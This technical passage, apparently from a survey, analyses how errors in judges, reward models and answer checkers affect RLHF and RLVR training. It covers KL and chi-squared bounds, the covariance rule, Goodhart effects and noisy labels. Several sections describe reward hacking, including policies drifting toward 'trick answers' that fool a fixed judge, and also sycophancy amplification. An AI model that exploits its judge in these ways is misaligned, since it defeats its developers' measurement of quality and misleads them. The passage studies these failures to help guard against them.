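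The other bound uses *chi-squared divergence*, which squares each response's change in probability, divides by the old probability and adds up the results:

$$\chi^2(\pi',\pi) = \sum_y \frac{(\pi'(y)-\pi(y))^2}{\pi(y)}, \qquad \big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi',\pi)\;\mathrm{Var}_\pi(e)}.$$

This bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality if we write each change in probability as π(y) times the relative change. In the example, the chi-squared divergence is 0.133 and the variance of the error is 0.168, which gives a bound of 0.15. That is looser than 0.12, but developers can estimate the variance by having people grade a sample of the old policy's responses, while no sample can establish $e_{\max}$.

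Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove a similar bound for errors in the score *difference* between two responses, which is all that comparisons can reveal. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) calls the same kind of chi-squared coefficient an "amplification factor" for reward-model error.

### Why a low average error is not enough

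Suppose the judge scores every response correctly except one falsehood, which it scores 1 instead of 0. The old policy gives this response once in 10,000 times. The judge's average error is 0.0001, and a test on 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of missing the flaw. If an update raises the falsehood's probability to 20%, the judge's average score is too high by 0.2. The chi-squared divergence is about 400, so the second bound gives √(400 × 0.0001) = 0.2, which again matches the actual error.

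In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a reward model with a low enough average error can't lead to a policy with high *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible policy. But they also prove that for any fixed error level, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret, and that penalizing distance from a reference policy doesn't remove the problem in general.

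How low the average error must be depends on the probability of the rarest response. If every response has a probability of at least m in the test data, an average absolute error of ε allows an error of up to ε/m on a single response. A 100-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a probability of about 10^−30. The reassuring half of the result therefore has no practical use for a language model.

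### The covariance rule for small steps

The bounds cover any update. For an exponential update with the judge's scores, there is an exact formula. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove it for any measurable property of a response, and use it to study when training makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. With true quality as the property, the formula for one prompt is

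$$\text{true gain} \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\pi\big(q,\, \exp(\hat q/\eta)\big)}{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\exp(\hat q/\eta)\big]} \;\approx\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(q, \hat q)}{\eta}.$$

The approximation holds for small steps (large η), when the update multiplies each probability by roughly 1 plus ($\hat q$(y) − average $\hat q$)/η. Multiplying each change in probability by q and adding up the products gives the covariance. With several prompts, the true gain is the average of the covariances *within* each prompt.

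The judge in the Australian example has a covariance of 0.0525 with true quality, so the rule predicts a true gain of about 0.053 at η = 1. The exact gain is 0.050. Although this judge approved of replacing "I don't know" with "Sydney", the exponential update still improves the policy because it shifts the policy most toward "Canberra", which the judge scores highest. Whether a flawed judge does harm therefore depends on the update as well as the judge.

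The same rule applies when a model learns by imitating a stronger one. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that if the imitation signal and the reward have negative covariance, a small enough step lowers both the imitation loss and the reward, so the loss curve improves even though the model gets worse.

### What the rule means for win rates

In Direct Nash Optimization, the scores are win probabilities against the current policy, so by the oracle's scores that policy averages exactly 0.5. If a judge supplies the scores for training, the true win rate over the previous model is therefore about

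$$0.5 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(\text{oracle's score},\; \text{judge's score})}{\eta}.$$

With an exact oracle, the covariance becomes a variance, so it can't be negative. It can be negative when a judge replaces the oracle. Suppose a judge prefers "Sydney" to "Canberra" with probability 0.7, and either of them to "I don't know" with probability 0.9. The judge's scores for "Canberra", "Sydney" and "I don't know" are 0.48, 0.66 and 0.14, while the oracle's are 0.675, 0.20 and 0.35. The covariance between the two sets of scores is −0.011.

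After one exact update with η = 1, the new model beats the old one in 51.9% of comparisons under the judge's preferences, as the theorem guarantees. But it wins only 48.7% under the oracle's preferences, and average quality falls from 0.65 to 0.62.

### A judge can rank prompts well and responses badly

Developers often test a judge by correlating its scores with human ratings over a large set of prompts and responses. This can give the wrong sign. Suppose a model gives each of two answers to each prompt half the time:

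| Prompt | Answer | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Easy | B | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Hard | C | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hard | D | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Over all four answers, the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality is 0.95 because the judge correctly gives lower scores to answers to the hard prompt, but within each prompt the correlation is −1. An exponential update with η = 0.1 raises the judge's average score by 0.023 and lowers average true quality by the same amount.

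Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. About 74% of the variance in the judge's scores, and 81% of the variance in the reference ratings, came from differences between prompts. Using the judge's scores to pick the best of four responses gave only 21% of the improvement over random selection that perfect selection would have given.

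The within-prompt correlation is still positive, so the covariance rule predicts that training with this judge will improve true quality, but more slowly than the headline figure suggests. If we measure both gains in within-prompt standard deviations, the true gain from a small step is the proxy gain times the within-prompt correlation. Raising the judge's average score by 0.1 would therefore raise true quality by 0.027.

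Landesberg tested selection, not training, and most of the responses came from different models or instructions. Samples from a single policy may differ less in quality, which would make the judge's task harder. But part of the judge's weakness came from the scoring format. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores, so 67% of pairs were tied. When it compared two responses directly, it achieved 61% of the possible improvement, versus 21% when it scored the responses in the same pairs separately. These pairs included 500 easy ones that raise both figures, but the gap is large enough to make direct comparison worth trying for a developer with a scoring judge.

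### How the sign changes during training

The covariance depends on the current policy, so a judge that passes a test at the start can fail it later. Shapira and colleagues point out that this can happen in a single large update, because a few bad responses with extremely high scores hardly affect the average but dominate once the update is strong enough.

Suppose a policy gives good answers 50% of the time (quality 1, judge's score 0.7), bad answers 49% of the time (quality 0, score 0.3) and a trick answer 1% of the time (quality 0, score 1). We apply the exponential update repeatedly with η = 1. The last two columns measure the distance from the starting policy, with KL averaged under the new policy.

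| Rounds | Judge's average | True quality | Correlation under the current policy | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.83 | −0.01 | 0.51 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.70 | −0.85 | 1.14 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.11 | −1.00 | 3.83 | 78 |

For six rounds, training mostly replaces bad answers with good ones. Few bad answers are left after that, so further gains in the judge's average score have to come from replacing good answers with ones that trick the judge. The judge stays the same throughout, and the average score it gives rises in every round.

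### Does a KL limit protect the target objective?

Most language model training penalizes KL divergence from a starting model, partly in the hope that the judge stays accurate nearby. This hope has some basis if the judge's errors are bounded, because limiting KL divergence also limits total variation. For example, if errors are at most 0.5, a KL limit of 0.01 keeps the change in average error below about 0.07. This bound limits how much harm the update can do, but doesn't show that the update improves the model.

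#### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true objective in ordinary behaviour. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Outside those states and actions, the proxy may be arbitrarily wrong.

Let G be the proxy gain over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the proxy under that policy. Their theorem states that the true gain, in standard deviations of the true reward, is at least

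$$\frac{1}{r}\Big(G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

It requires that the new policy never does anything the base policy never does, since otherwise chi-squared is infinite.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, improved the bound by finding the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. In standard deviations, the true reward is r times the proxy plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Part of the policy's movement has gone into raising the proxy, and only the rest can work against the remainder:

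$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; rG - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}.$$

This raises the lower bound. But both bounds are positive under the same condition, G² > (1 − r²)χ², so the newer one doesn't certify any update that the older one doesn't.

For a small exponential update, G² is almost equal to χ², so any positive correlation is enough, as the covariance rule also implies. Larger steps are harder to certify. In the example with trick answers, r starts at 0.94. Liu and colleagues' bound guarantees a true gain of 0.20 after ten rounds but allows a loss of 0.39 after 20, and both figures match the actual results.

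The guarantee only gives a lower bound on quality relative to the base policy, though, so it doesn't ensure monotone improvement. Between rounds 6 and 10, true quality falls from 0.83 to 0.70 while the bound stays positive.

The condition is also hard for a realistic judge to meet. Landesberg's overall correlation of 0.47 requires G² to exceed 0.78χ². But training changes only the responses, and only 26% of the variance in that judge's scores lies within prompts, so G² can't exceed 0.26χ² and the bound would certify no update. If we instead use the within-prompt correlation of 0.27 and measure G in within-prompt standard deviations, the requirement becomes G² > 0.93χ², which only small steps can meet.

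The bound also weakens for long responses, because 1 + χ² multiplies over tokens while KL divergence adds. If every token independently has a chi-squared divergence of 0.001, a 4,096-token response has a KL divergence of about 2 but a chi-squared divergence of about 59. Even with a judge at r = 0.9, the average judge score would have to rise by more than three standard deviations before the bound became positive.

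Laidlaw and colleagues recommend replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty on the states and actions visited. They tested this in four simulated environments and in language model training, where a large reward model served as the true reward. For language models the choice made little difference, with a median true reward of 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL, a gap within the spread between runs. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16.

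The contrast was much greater in a simulation of insulin dosing, where small changes in each dose add up over time. With a KL penalty on action choices, the policy scored −73,400, about the same as the base policy's −72,600. A chi-squared penalty over states and actions raised the score to −47,600. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer could not identify without the true reward. Still, they suggest that the choice of what to penalize matters more in long tasks than in single responses.

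#### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a stronger negative result about KL. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy and has a finite mean, a policy can have an average proxy reward as high as you like while its KL divergence from the base policy is as close to zero as you like. If true quality isn't heavy-tailed, such policies are no better than the base policy in the limit.

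Suppose the probability that a judge's score exceeds t is 1/t³. Scores above a million have a probability of 10^−18. A policy that produces such responses once in 100,000 times raises the average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. Almost every response stays the same, so true quality barely changes. The chi-squared divergence is about 100 million, so a chi-squared penalty would prevent this change in policy. But if the error has infinite variance, the chi-squared bound gives no protection either.

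The theorem doesn't apply to a judge with bounded scores, such as grades from 1 to 10 or win probabilities. Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models and found tails that looked mostly light. They searched for high-scoring text but found nothing that would help a policy exploit the reward model. A policy that used their highest-scoring text 1% of the time would raise its average score by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.

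They also prove that if the error and true quality are independent and both have light tails, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. They concede that independence seems not to hold in practice, and some weaker conditions that sound sufficient are not. Suppose a judge is unbiased at every level of quality but makes errors only on responses of average quality. The responses with the very highest scores are then mostly average ones that the judge overrated. Light tails alone rule out only one kind of failure. In the example with trick answers, training fails even though the scores are bounded, because the trick answers combine high error with low quality.

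#### Errors from too little data

Huang and colleagues instead study errors that arise from having too few comparisons, even when those comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model and use answers from a reference policy. In one of their examples, a policy gives a safe answer of quality 0.5 half the time. It also has two rare answers, one of quality 1 and one of quality 0, and its remaining answers have quality 0. With 1,000 comparisons and a probability of 0.0005 for each rare answer, there is about a 14% chance that neither appears in the data, in which case the reward model may confuse the two.

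In this case, the average quality at the start is 0.25. With a penalty weight of 0.05, we calculate that the KL-penalized policy gives the worthless rare answer 96% of the time, and its average quality falls to 0.02. Adding a chi-squared penalty of the same weight raises the average to 0.50. With a weight of 0.15, the averages are 0.47 for KL alone and 0.43 for both penalties. KL alone works almost as well here if its weight is chosen well, but a bad choice lowers quality far more than it does with both penalties, and the developer has no true scores to guide the choice.

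Huang and colleagues turn the combined penalty into a small change to the DPO loss. Their theorem bounds how far the trained policy falls short of *any* comparison policy. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of preference comparisons and grows with the square root of 1 + χ², where χ² is the χ² divergence between the comparison policy and the reference. When the comparison policy is the reference itself, the bound guarantees that training can't make the model much worse. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, bounded scores, and a family of policies that contains the ideal solution.

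The bound is problematically large because it contains the factor exp(2R), where R is the range of true scores on the Bradley–Terry scale. If the best response beats the worst one 99.3% of the time, R is 5 and the factor is about 22,000. Ignoring the theorem's unspecified constants, it takes around half a billion comparisons before the bound rules out any outcome.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) reply in defence of KL in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*. They prove that a KL penalty is enough if the algorithm also lowers each estimated reward by an amount that reflects its uncertainty. The data then only have to cover the responses that the best policy favours. With chi-squared and similar penalties, the algorithm needs neither the correction nor that coverage. But they measure success by true reward *minus the penalty*,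 so a policy can be nearly optimal by this standard and still have a lower true reward than one farther from the reference.

The two sides of the dispute mostly address different errors. More data would correct the errors that Huang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues study, because the labels in their work are right on average. More labels would not correct the bias of a judge that prefers confident falsehoods. The correlation results are relevant to such a judge, but they require a measurement of true quality from another source.

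### How errors accumulate over rounds

With one fixed judge, the intermediate average errors cancel when the error identity is summed over many rounds. The total true gain is therefore the total proxy gain minus the change in the judge's average error from start to end.

The *bounds* add up across rounds rather than cancel, because each one allows for the worst case in its own round. If each round moves 0.05 of probability and errors can reach 0.5, the allowance is 0.05 per round. After 20 rounds the total allowance is 1, the full range of quality. The total proxy gain can't exceed 1, so the bound can no longer guarantee any improvement.

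A developer also can't count on the actual errors to cancel, because a fixed judge favours the same responses in every round. In the example with trick answers, the trick's share grows by a factor of at most about 1.6 per round, yet it rises from 1% to 89% in 20 rounds. Small steps keep each policy close to the previous one, but after many rounds the policy can still end up far from the one on which the developer tested the judge.

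The remedy is to correct the proxy as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a reward model fitted to the first policy's responses becomes systematically wrong for later policies. Its method refits the reward model every few updates and gives more weight to old examples that the current policy is likely to produce. This improved results on summarization and chat.

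Reweighting uses no new labels, so it can't reveal a flaw in responses that nobody has graded. It also becomes less effective as the policy moves away from the one that produced the graded responses, because n reweighted examples are worth roughly n/(1 + χ²) fresh ones, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the current policy from the earlier one. In the example with trick answers, 10,000 graded responses from the starting policy are worth about 1,100 fresh ones after ten rounds and 126 after twenty.

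Grading fresh responses in every round takes more work, but then only the chi-squared divergence of a single round matters. If that divergence is 0.04 and refitting keeps the variance of the judge's error at 0.01, the allowance is √(0.04 × 0.01) = 0.02 per round. A round is a certified improvement if the refitted judge's average score rises by more than 0.02. Judges from different rounds may use different scales, so the same judge has to score both the old and the new policy.

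Twenty such rounds still allow a total error of 0.4. To keep the total below 0.04 however long training lasts, the error allowed per round would have to halve each time. Each halving typically takes four times as many labels, because the variance of a fitted model's error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of labels. The sixth round would therefore need about 1,000 times as many labels as the first.

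## Random label noise: when it only slows improvement and when it does more

An annotator who sometimes clicks the wrong button, regardless of the responses, makes random errors. These errors don't consistently push updates in one direction, as a judge that overrates confident answers does. An improvement guarantee can therefore hold despite many of them. Much of the disagreement about noisy rewards comes from calling errors random when they depend on the prompt or the response.

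### Flipped comparisons

Suppose the oracle prefers response y to response z with probability P, and chance then flips each recorded label with probability ρ. The recorded preference has probability

$$\tilde P = (1-\rho)P + \rho(1-P), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tilde P - \tfrac12 = (1-2\rho)\big(P - \tfrac12\big).$$

Every margin shrinks by the same factor and keeps its sign as long as ρ is below one half, even when preferences are intransitive.

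In Direct Nash Optimization, the scores are average preference probabilities, so noise shrinks their distance from 0.5 by the same factor. The exponential update with noisy scores equals the exact update with η/(1−2ρ) in place of η. The noise therefore only shortens the step, and the new model still wins at least half of its comparisons with the old one under the *true* oracle. In the Australian chatbot example with η = 1 and ρ = 0.2, the new model's win rate is 52.8%, compared with 54.4% without noise.

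This assumes unlimited labels. With a flip rate of ρ, estimating the smaller margin to the same relative accuracy takes about 1/(1−2ρ)² times as many comparisons, which is 2.8 times as many at ρ = 0.2 and 25 times at ρ = 0.4. The flip rate also has to be the same for every pair. If annotators usually choose wrongly 5% of the time, but 60% of the time when the worse answer sounds more confident, the margin reverses on those pairs.

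### Binary checkers

A program that marks answers right or wrong can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Its *Youden index*, J, is the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, which equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. For comparisons flipped with probability ρ, J is 1 − 2ρ.

If a share p of the policy's answers to a prompt is correct, the covariance between the checker's verdict and true correctness is

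$$p\cdot \mathrm{TPR} - p\,\big[p\cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}\big] \;=\; J\,p(1-p),$$

where TPR and FPR are the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. By the covariance rule for small steps, the true gain is therefore J times what a perfect checker would give.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, quotes two measurements on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Both come from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

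| Checker | False negatives | False positives | J | Covariance at p = 0.5 (perfect: 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.224 |
| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 | 0.126 |

On a hard prompt where only 10% of answers are correct, 78% of the answers that the language model checker accepts are wrong. Training on its verdicts still helps at first, because the checker is 2.5 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one.

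The covariance formula is exact for any checker, random or not, if we measure J on the current policy's answers to the prompt. If the errors are random, J also stays the same when the policy changes. But a real checker usually gives the same response the same verdict every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) makes this point about software tests, which keep accepting the same wrong programs, whereas flips redrawn at every attempt average out. If the policy learns to produce responses that trigger false positives, J falls during training, which is the subject of the next section. Fixed errors don't always lead to this. In the paper's experiment, leaky tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on new problems hardly changed.

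### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what a constant J implies for a whole training run. They study Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to one prompt, scores them, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. After this step, correct answers score J/σ higher on average than wrong ones, where σ is the standard deviation of the checker's verdicts. The share of correct answers then changes at a speed proportional to

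$$\frac{J}{\sigma}\; p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Only J can be negative here, so its sign decides the outcome. Accuracy on the prompt rises toward 100% if J is positive, drifts without direction if J is zero, and falls toward zero if J is negative. As long as J is positive, noise changes how fast training goes but not where it ends, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate".

The result depends on several assumptions. The model treats each prompt as a separate problem, so learning on one doesn't affect another. The chance of a label error depends only on whether the answer is correct. The model also assumes small steps, no KL penalty, and groups large enough for sampling noise to average out. Finally, the policy must sometimes answer the prompt correctly, since it never samples an answer with zero probability.

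Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems and flipping test results at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,410 steps.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
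| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change fits the theory well. The "not fate" half, that noise doesn't change the final accuracy, remains open because the runs stopped while the noisy ones were still behind, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about the eventual accuracy. The collapse at J = −0.1 is also far faster than the theory predicts. At the starting accuracy, the formula gives this run about an eighth of the speed of the run with J = 0.3 and no false positives, yet its accuracy moved four times as far. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer responses, which scored zero when they exceeded the length limit and so lowered J further.

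### Why false positives can cost more at the same J

The two runs with J = 0.3 ended 1.4 points apart. Rad and colleagues link this gap to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict a gap in the opposite direction. In the formulas, the remaining error shrinks like 1/t² without false negatives and only like 1/t with them, so the run with only false positives should converge faster.

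The factor J/σ explains the gap better. At 12.8% accuracy, a checker with 70% false negatives accepts 4% of answers, so σ is 0.19. A checker with 70% false positives accepts 74%, so σ is 0.44, and this larger σ makes learning 2.3 times slower. Once accuracy on a prompt passes 50%, false negatives slow learning more, so neither kind of random error is always worse.

This may also explain an apparent contradiction. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that false negatives did more damage than false positives in training two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Small models can solve most of these problems after training, so much of that training probably took place at success rates above 50%.

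In the same experiment, using more computation to generate many more responses per prompt did not close the gap between noisy and clean training. This counts against a simple reading of "rate, not fate", but more responses only make each update more precise. In theory, noisy training needs more *steps*, because noise makes the average update smaller. For the language-model checker in the earlier table, the formula implies twice as many steps at 50% accuracy and 3.2 times as many at 10%.

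### Fixed budgets and KL penalties

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that, with a KL penalty, training under noise settles at a lower accuracy than training without noise, though still above the starting model when J is positive. The calculation is simplest for Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its ideal policy multiplies the starting odds of a correct answer by exp(J/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. From a starting accuracy of 30% with β = 0.5, training leads to 76% with a perfect checker and 54% with one that has J = 0.5, and further training doesn't close the gap.

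El Mansouri and colleagues flipped rewards at random for ten epochs of Dr. GRPO. The noise lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points. J alone doesn't predict the size of the loss, since the same noise (J = 0.3) on the same mathematics benchmark lowered accuracy by 0.2 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 27.4 points for Qwen3-4B.

The lower endpoint can't explain these losses either. With the penalty weight used, 0.01, even J = 0.1 would multiply the odds by about 22,000, so the ideal policy would be almost perfect. The fixed budget and the lack of clipping are more likely causes. In a short test with Llama-3.2-1B, restoring PPO's clipping raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points.

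El Mansouri and colleagues also extend an improvement bound for GRPO to noisy rewards. For a single prompt, the noisy surrogate gain is exactly J/σ times the true gain. When J is positive, the two therefore have the same sign, and the bound needs no penalty. Over many prompts, the bound needs a penalty because J/σ differs between prompts, and a weighted average can rise while true accuracy falls. Without noise, the bound can never guarantee an improvement, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no reward is at most 0.5, which makes the penalty at least as large as the surrogate gain.

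### A positive average J can hide prompts where J is negative

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the reward for every response to a random subset of questions. J is −1 on the reversed questions and 1 on the rest, so it averages 0.2 when 40% are reversed. At that level, Qwen2.5-7B still reached a peak of 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. At 50%, where the average J is zero, training failed. Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% with only 30% of questions reversed, even though the average J was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning before training.

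Qwen had little opportunity to learn wrong answers to the reversed questions, which it should have learned if each prompt were a separate problem. The run used 128 questions per step for about 150 steps, or about 19,200 of the 57,000 available, so it could have finished without repeating any. Nothing distinguished the reversed questions from the others, so the model could learn only what helped on average.

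The outcome is different when the model can tell the two groups of prompts apart. Suppose a checker has J = 0.9 on 70% of prompts and J = −0.1 on the other 30%, perhaps because its answer key uses an outdated convention in one subject. The average J is 0.6, which looks safe. The checker accepts 5% of wrong answers in the large group and 50% in the small one. Accuracy starts at 50% on every prompt, and each round applies the exponential update with η = 1, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(J).

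| Round | Accuracy, J = 0.9 | Accuracy, J = −0.1 | Overall accuracy | Share the checker accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48.5% |
| 5 | 99% | 38% | 81% | 79.7% |
| 10 | 100% | 27% | 78% | 80.7% |
| 20 | 100% | 12% | 74% | 81.1% |

The large group improves quickly and then levels off, so the small group's slow decline determines the trend in later rounds. True accuracy falls after about round 5, while the checker's score keeps rising. A noise rate averaged over all prompts would not reveal this problem.

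Error rates do vary this much in practice. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites a study in which a language-model checker without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. J is negative on the hardest quarter if the checker accepts more than 51% of wrong answers there. In the same study, the checker's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 32% to 83% as the models writing them became stronger. The survey doesn't give both rates for the same problems, but it is quite possible that J is negative on some of them.

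It also matters whether errors affect whole groups or individual responses. Gupta and Joshi report that Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found that reversing the rewards of whole groups up to 15% of the time kept the best validation reward within 2 points of clean training. Flipping 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points, although J was higher. Lv and colleagues had expected individual flips to matter less. The normalization in GRPO may explain the result. If all eight responses in a group are wrong and the checker accepts one by mistake, that response gets a standardized score of 2.6, which pushes the model strongly toward a wrong answer. Reversing the rewards of the whole group still gives all eight responses the same score, so the error has no effect.

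### Wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes

An incorrect answer key can make J negative without any randomness. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 50% of the time, gives one popular wrong answer 30% of the time and other wrong answers 20% of the time. If the key contains the popular wrong answer, the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts 60% of wrong ones, so J is −0.6. If the key contains a wrong answer that the model never gives, J is zero and the prompt has no effect. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) builds its analysis on the condition that a label influences training only if the current policy can produce a response that matches it.

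Keys written by another model are likely to contain the harmful kind of error, because models share common mistakes. If 10% of prompts have a key like the one above and the rest have perfect keys, the average J is still 0.84.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested such labels using wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they then trained. An earlier study had used the same labels and concluded that even training entirely on wrong labels did little harm. Zhu and Kang checked the labels with GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 and manual samples, and removed 16.4% of the data because the answers marked wrong were correct or the key was incomplete. The model trained on the remaining labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the one trained on clean data, and about the same as one rewarded only for its answer's format. The average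 loss over their benchmarks grew steadily from 1.5 points at 10% wrong labels to 9.8 at 100%.

Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected the mistakes they found in 62% of them. Five models had 5 to 12% lower accuracy when trained on the original labels than when trained on the corrected ones.

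J doesn't explain all the results in these experiments. When the labels were random integers, almost no response could match them, so J was close to zero and accuracy should hardly have moved, but it fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. The outcome also depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct labels with each model's most frequent wrong answer and found that Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all labels were wrong. Llama models earned high training rewards but generalized worse, which suggests that they learned the wrong answers.

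### The dispute over gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards, even though a reward that ignores the response has J = 0 and should not improve the model. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

The proposed explanation is PPO's clipping, which GRPO also uses. A token with probability 0.9 can't reach the usual limit of a 20% increase, because its probability would exceed 1, so clipping restricts only decreases. Random updates then favour whatever the model already tends to write, which for Qwen includes a useful habit of reasoning in code.

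*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) accepts that clipping favours likely tokens but argues that the model is recalling memorized answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards brought no meaningful gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds the clipping effect too small to provide a learning signal, and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that contamination alone can't explain the gains, because uninformative rewards help where a model is already strong at the task and fail where it is weak.

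The memorization evidence is the most direct, but it concerns one family of models on old benchmarks and can't explain gains elsewhere. Lv and colleagues found some support for the view that training can bring out existing skills. They rewarded phrases such as "first, I need to" without checking any answers, and Qwen2.5-7B briefly reached 70.2% on MATH-500 before its responses became too long to finish.

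Whichever side of the dispute is right, if a reward with no information can raise a benchmark score by 21 points, a rise of that size under a noisy checker is not evidence that the checker's J is positive. A run with random rewards on the same model and benchmark is a fairer baseline than the untrained model.

### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows the error rates can try to undo the noise. For comparisons, Chowdhury and colleagues proposed a robust DPO loss in 2024:

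$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\rho)\,L(y \text{ beats } z) \;-\; \rho\,L(z \text{ beats } y)}{1-2\rho}.$$

Averaged over the random flips, this loss equals the loss on clean labels. With ρ = 0.2, the recorded preference gets a weight of 1.33 and its opposite a weight of −0.33. On a single pair, however, the negatively weighted term has no lower limit. Ordinary DPO's gradient shrinks as the gap between the two scores widens, while the robust loss's gradient never falls below 0.33 of DPO's maximum. The correction can therefore worsen DPO's tendency to push probabilities to extremes on pairs that appear only once.

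For checkers, the usual correction replaces the verdict $\tilde r$ (1 or 0) with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \mathrm{FPR}}{J}.$$

With the language-model checker from MATH-500, an accepted answer scores 1.32 and a rejected one −0.67. Averaged over the noise, correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to work from 2020 and applies it to a judge that decides from images whether an agent has completed its task. Because the formula divides by J, the corrected rewards become very noisy when J is small. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a second, "forward" correction that needs only the false-negative rate, and find it more stable under heavy noise. A small language model can estimate that rate during training by rechecking some answers that a rule-based checker rejected.

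If the error rates are the same for all prompts, GRPO's normalization cancels the first correction completely. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group average removes the correction's shift, leaving only a reward term 1/J times as large. A developer could get the same effect by raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues, who used one pair of error rates for all prompts, report gains of up to 6.7 points on mathematics with real reward models. In one of their tests with artificial noise, the corrected model reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for a model trained without noise. This suggests that part of the benefit came from a better step size.

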